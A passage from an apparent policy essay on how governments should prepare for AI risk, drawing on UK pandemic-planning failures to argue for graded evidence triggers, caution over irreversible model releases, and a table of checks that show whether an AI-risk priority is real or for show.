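Preparation also takes people away from other work. The officials who left pandemic planning in 2018 were preparing for a no-deal Brexit that never happened. Those preparations did give the government about 15,000 extra staff whom it could move to the Covid-19 response, and two former ministers told the inquiry that this had helped. But staffing an AI programme with people from the pandemic team would recreate the problem that Hallett described.

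A government should set a series of triggers instead of a single one for drastic action, because weak evidence can justify a cheap measure but not an expensive one. Suppose, for illustration, that acting too late would cost a country £100 billion more than acting in time. A reporting duty that costs £50 million is then worth having if the chance that it prevents this loss is above 0.05 per cent (£50 million ÷ £100 billion). For a long halt to frontier training that costs £10 billion, the chance would have to be above 10 per cent.

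As Barnett suggests, it matters whether a decision can be reversed. If a government delays the release of a model's parameters and the fear proves groundless, it can allow the release a few months later, though the delay will have done some harm to the firms and researchers who were waiting. If it permits the release and the fear proves right, it can't undo the release. The trigger for delaying a step that can't be undone should therefore require less evidence than the trigger for delaying one that can.

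### Signs to look for within a year

An outsider can check the following a year after a government declares AI risk a priority.

| What to check | The priority is probably real | It is probably for show |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | One named minister answers for AI emergencies, and the committee meets regularly | Departments refer questions to each other |
| Money | The testing body has funding for several years and has filled its posts | Ministers announce the same sum again |
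| Access | Testers assess new frontier models before release or within weeks | Ministers quote the developers' own tests |
| Rehearsal | Ministers have practised for a loss of control, and each fault has a person and a date beside it | Only officials took part, or nobody was given the follow-up work |
| Triggers | A parliamentary committee has seen them, and any event that crossed one led to a decision | The thresholds are vague, or the government changes them when an event comes close |
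| Reporting | The yearly report lists what is late | It lists only achievements |
| Staying power | The work continues through an unrelated crisis | Staff move elsewhere and meetings lapse |

Staying power is the hardest of these to fake, and the lack of it did the most damage to British pandemic planning after Cygnus. As of December 2026, Britain does well on technical staff. But it has only recently regained access to the newest American models, its AI minister's Cabinet seat does not settle who would run an emergency, and its thresholds for catastrophic risks are internal. Members of any parliament can find out most of this through written questions, which take little effort. In 2019, a British MP could have asked when the ministers responsible for pandemic planning had last met as a committee, and the correct answer would have been February 2017.
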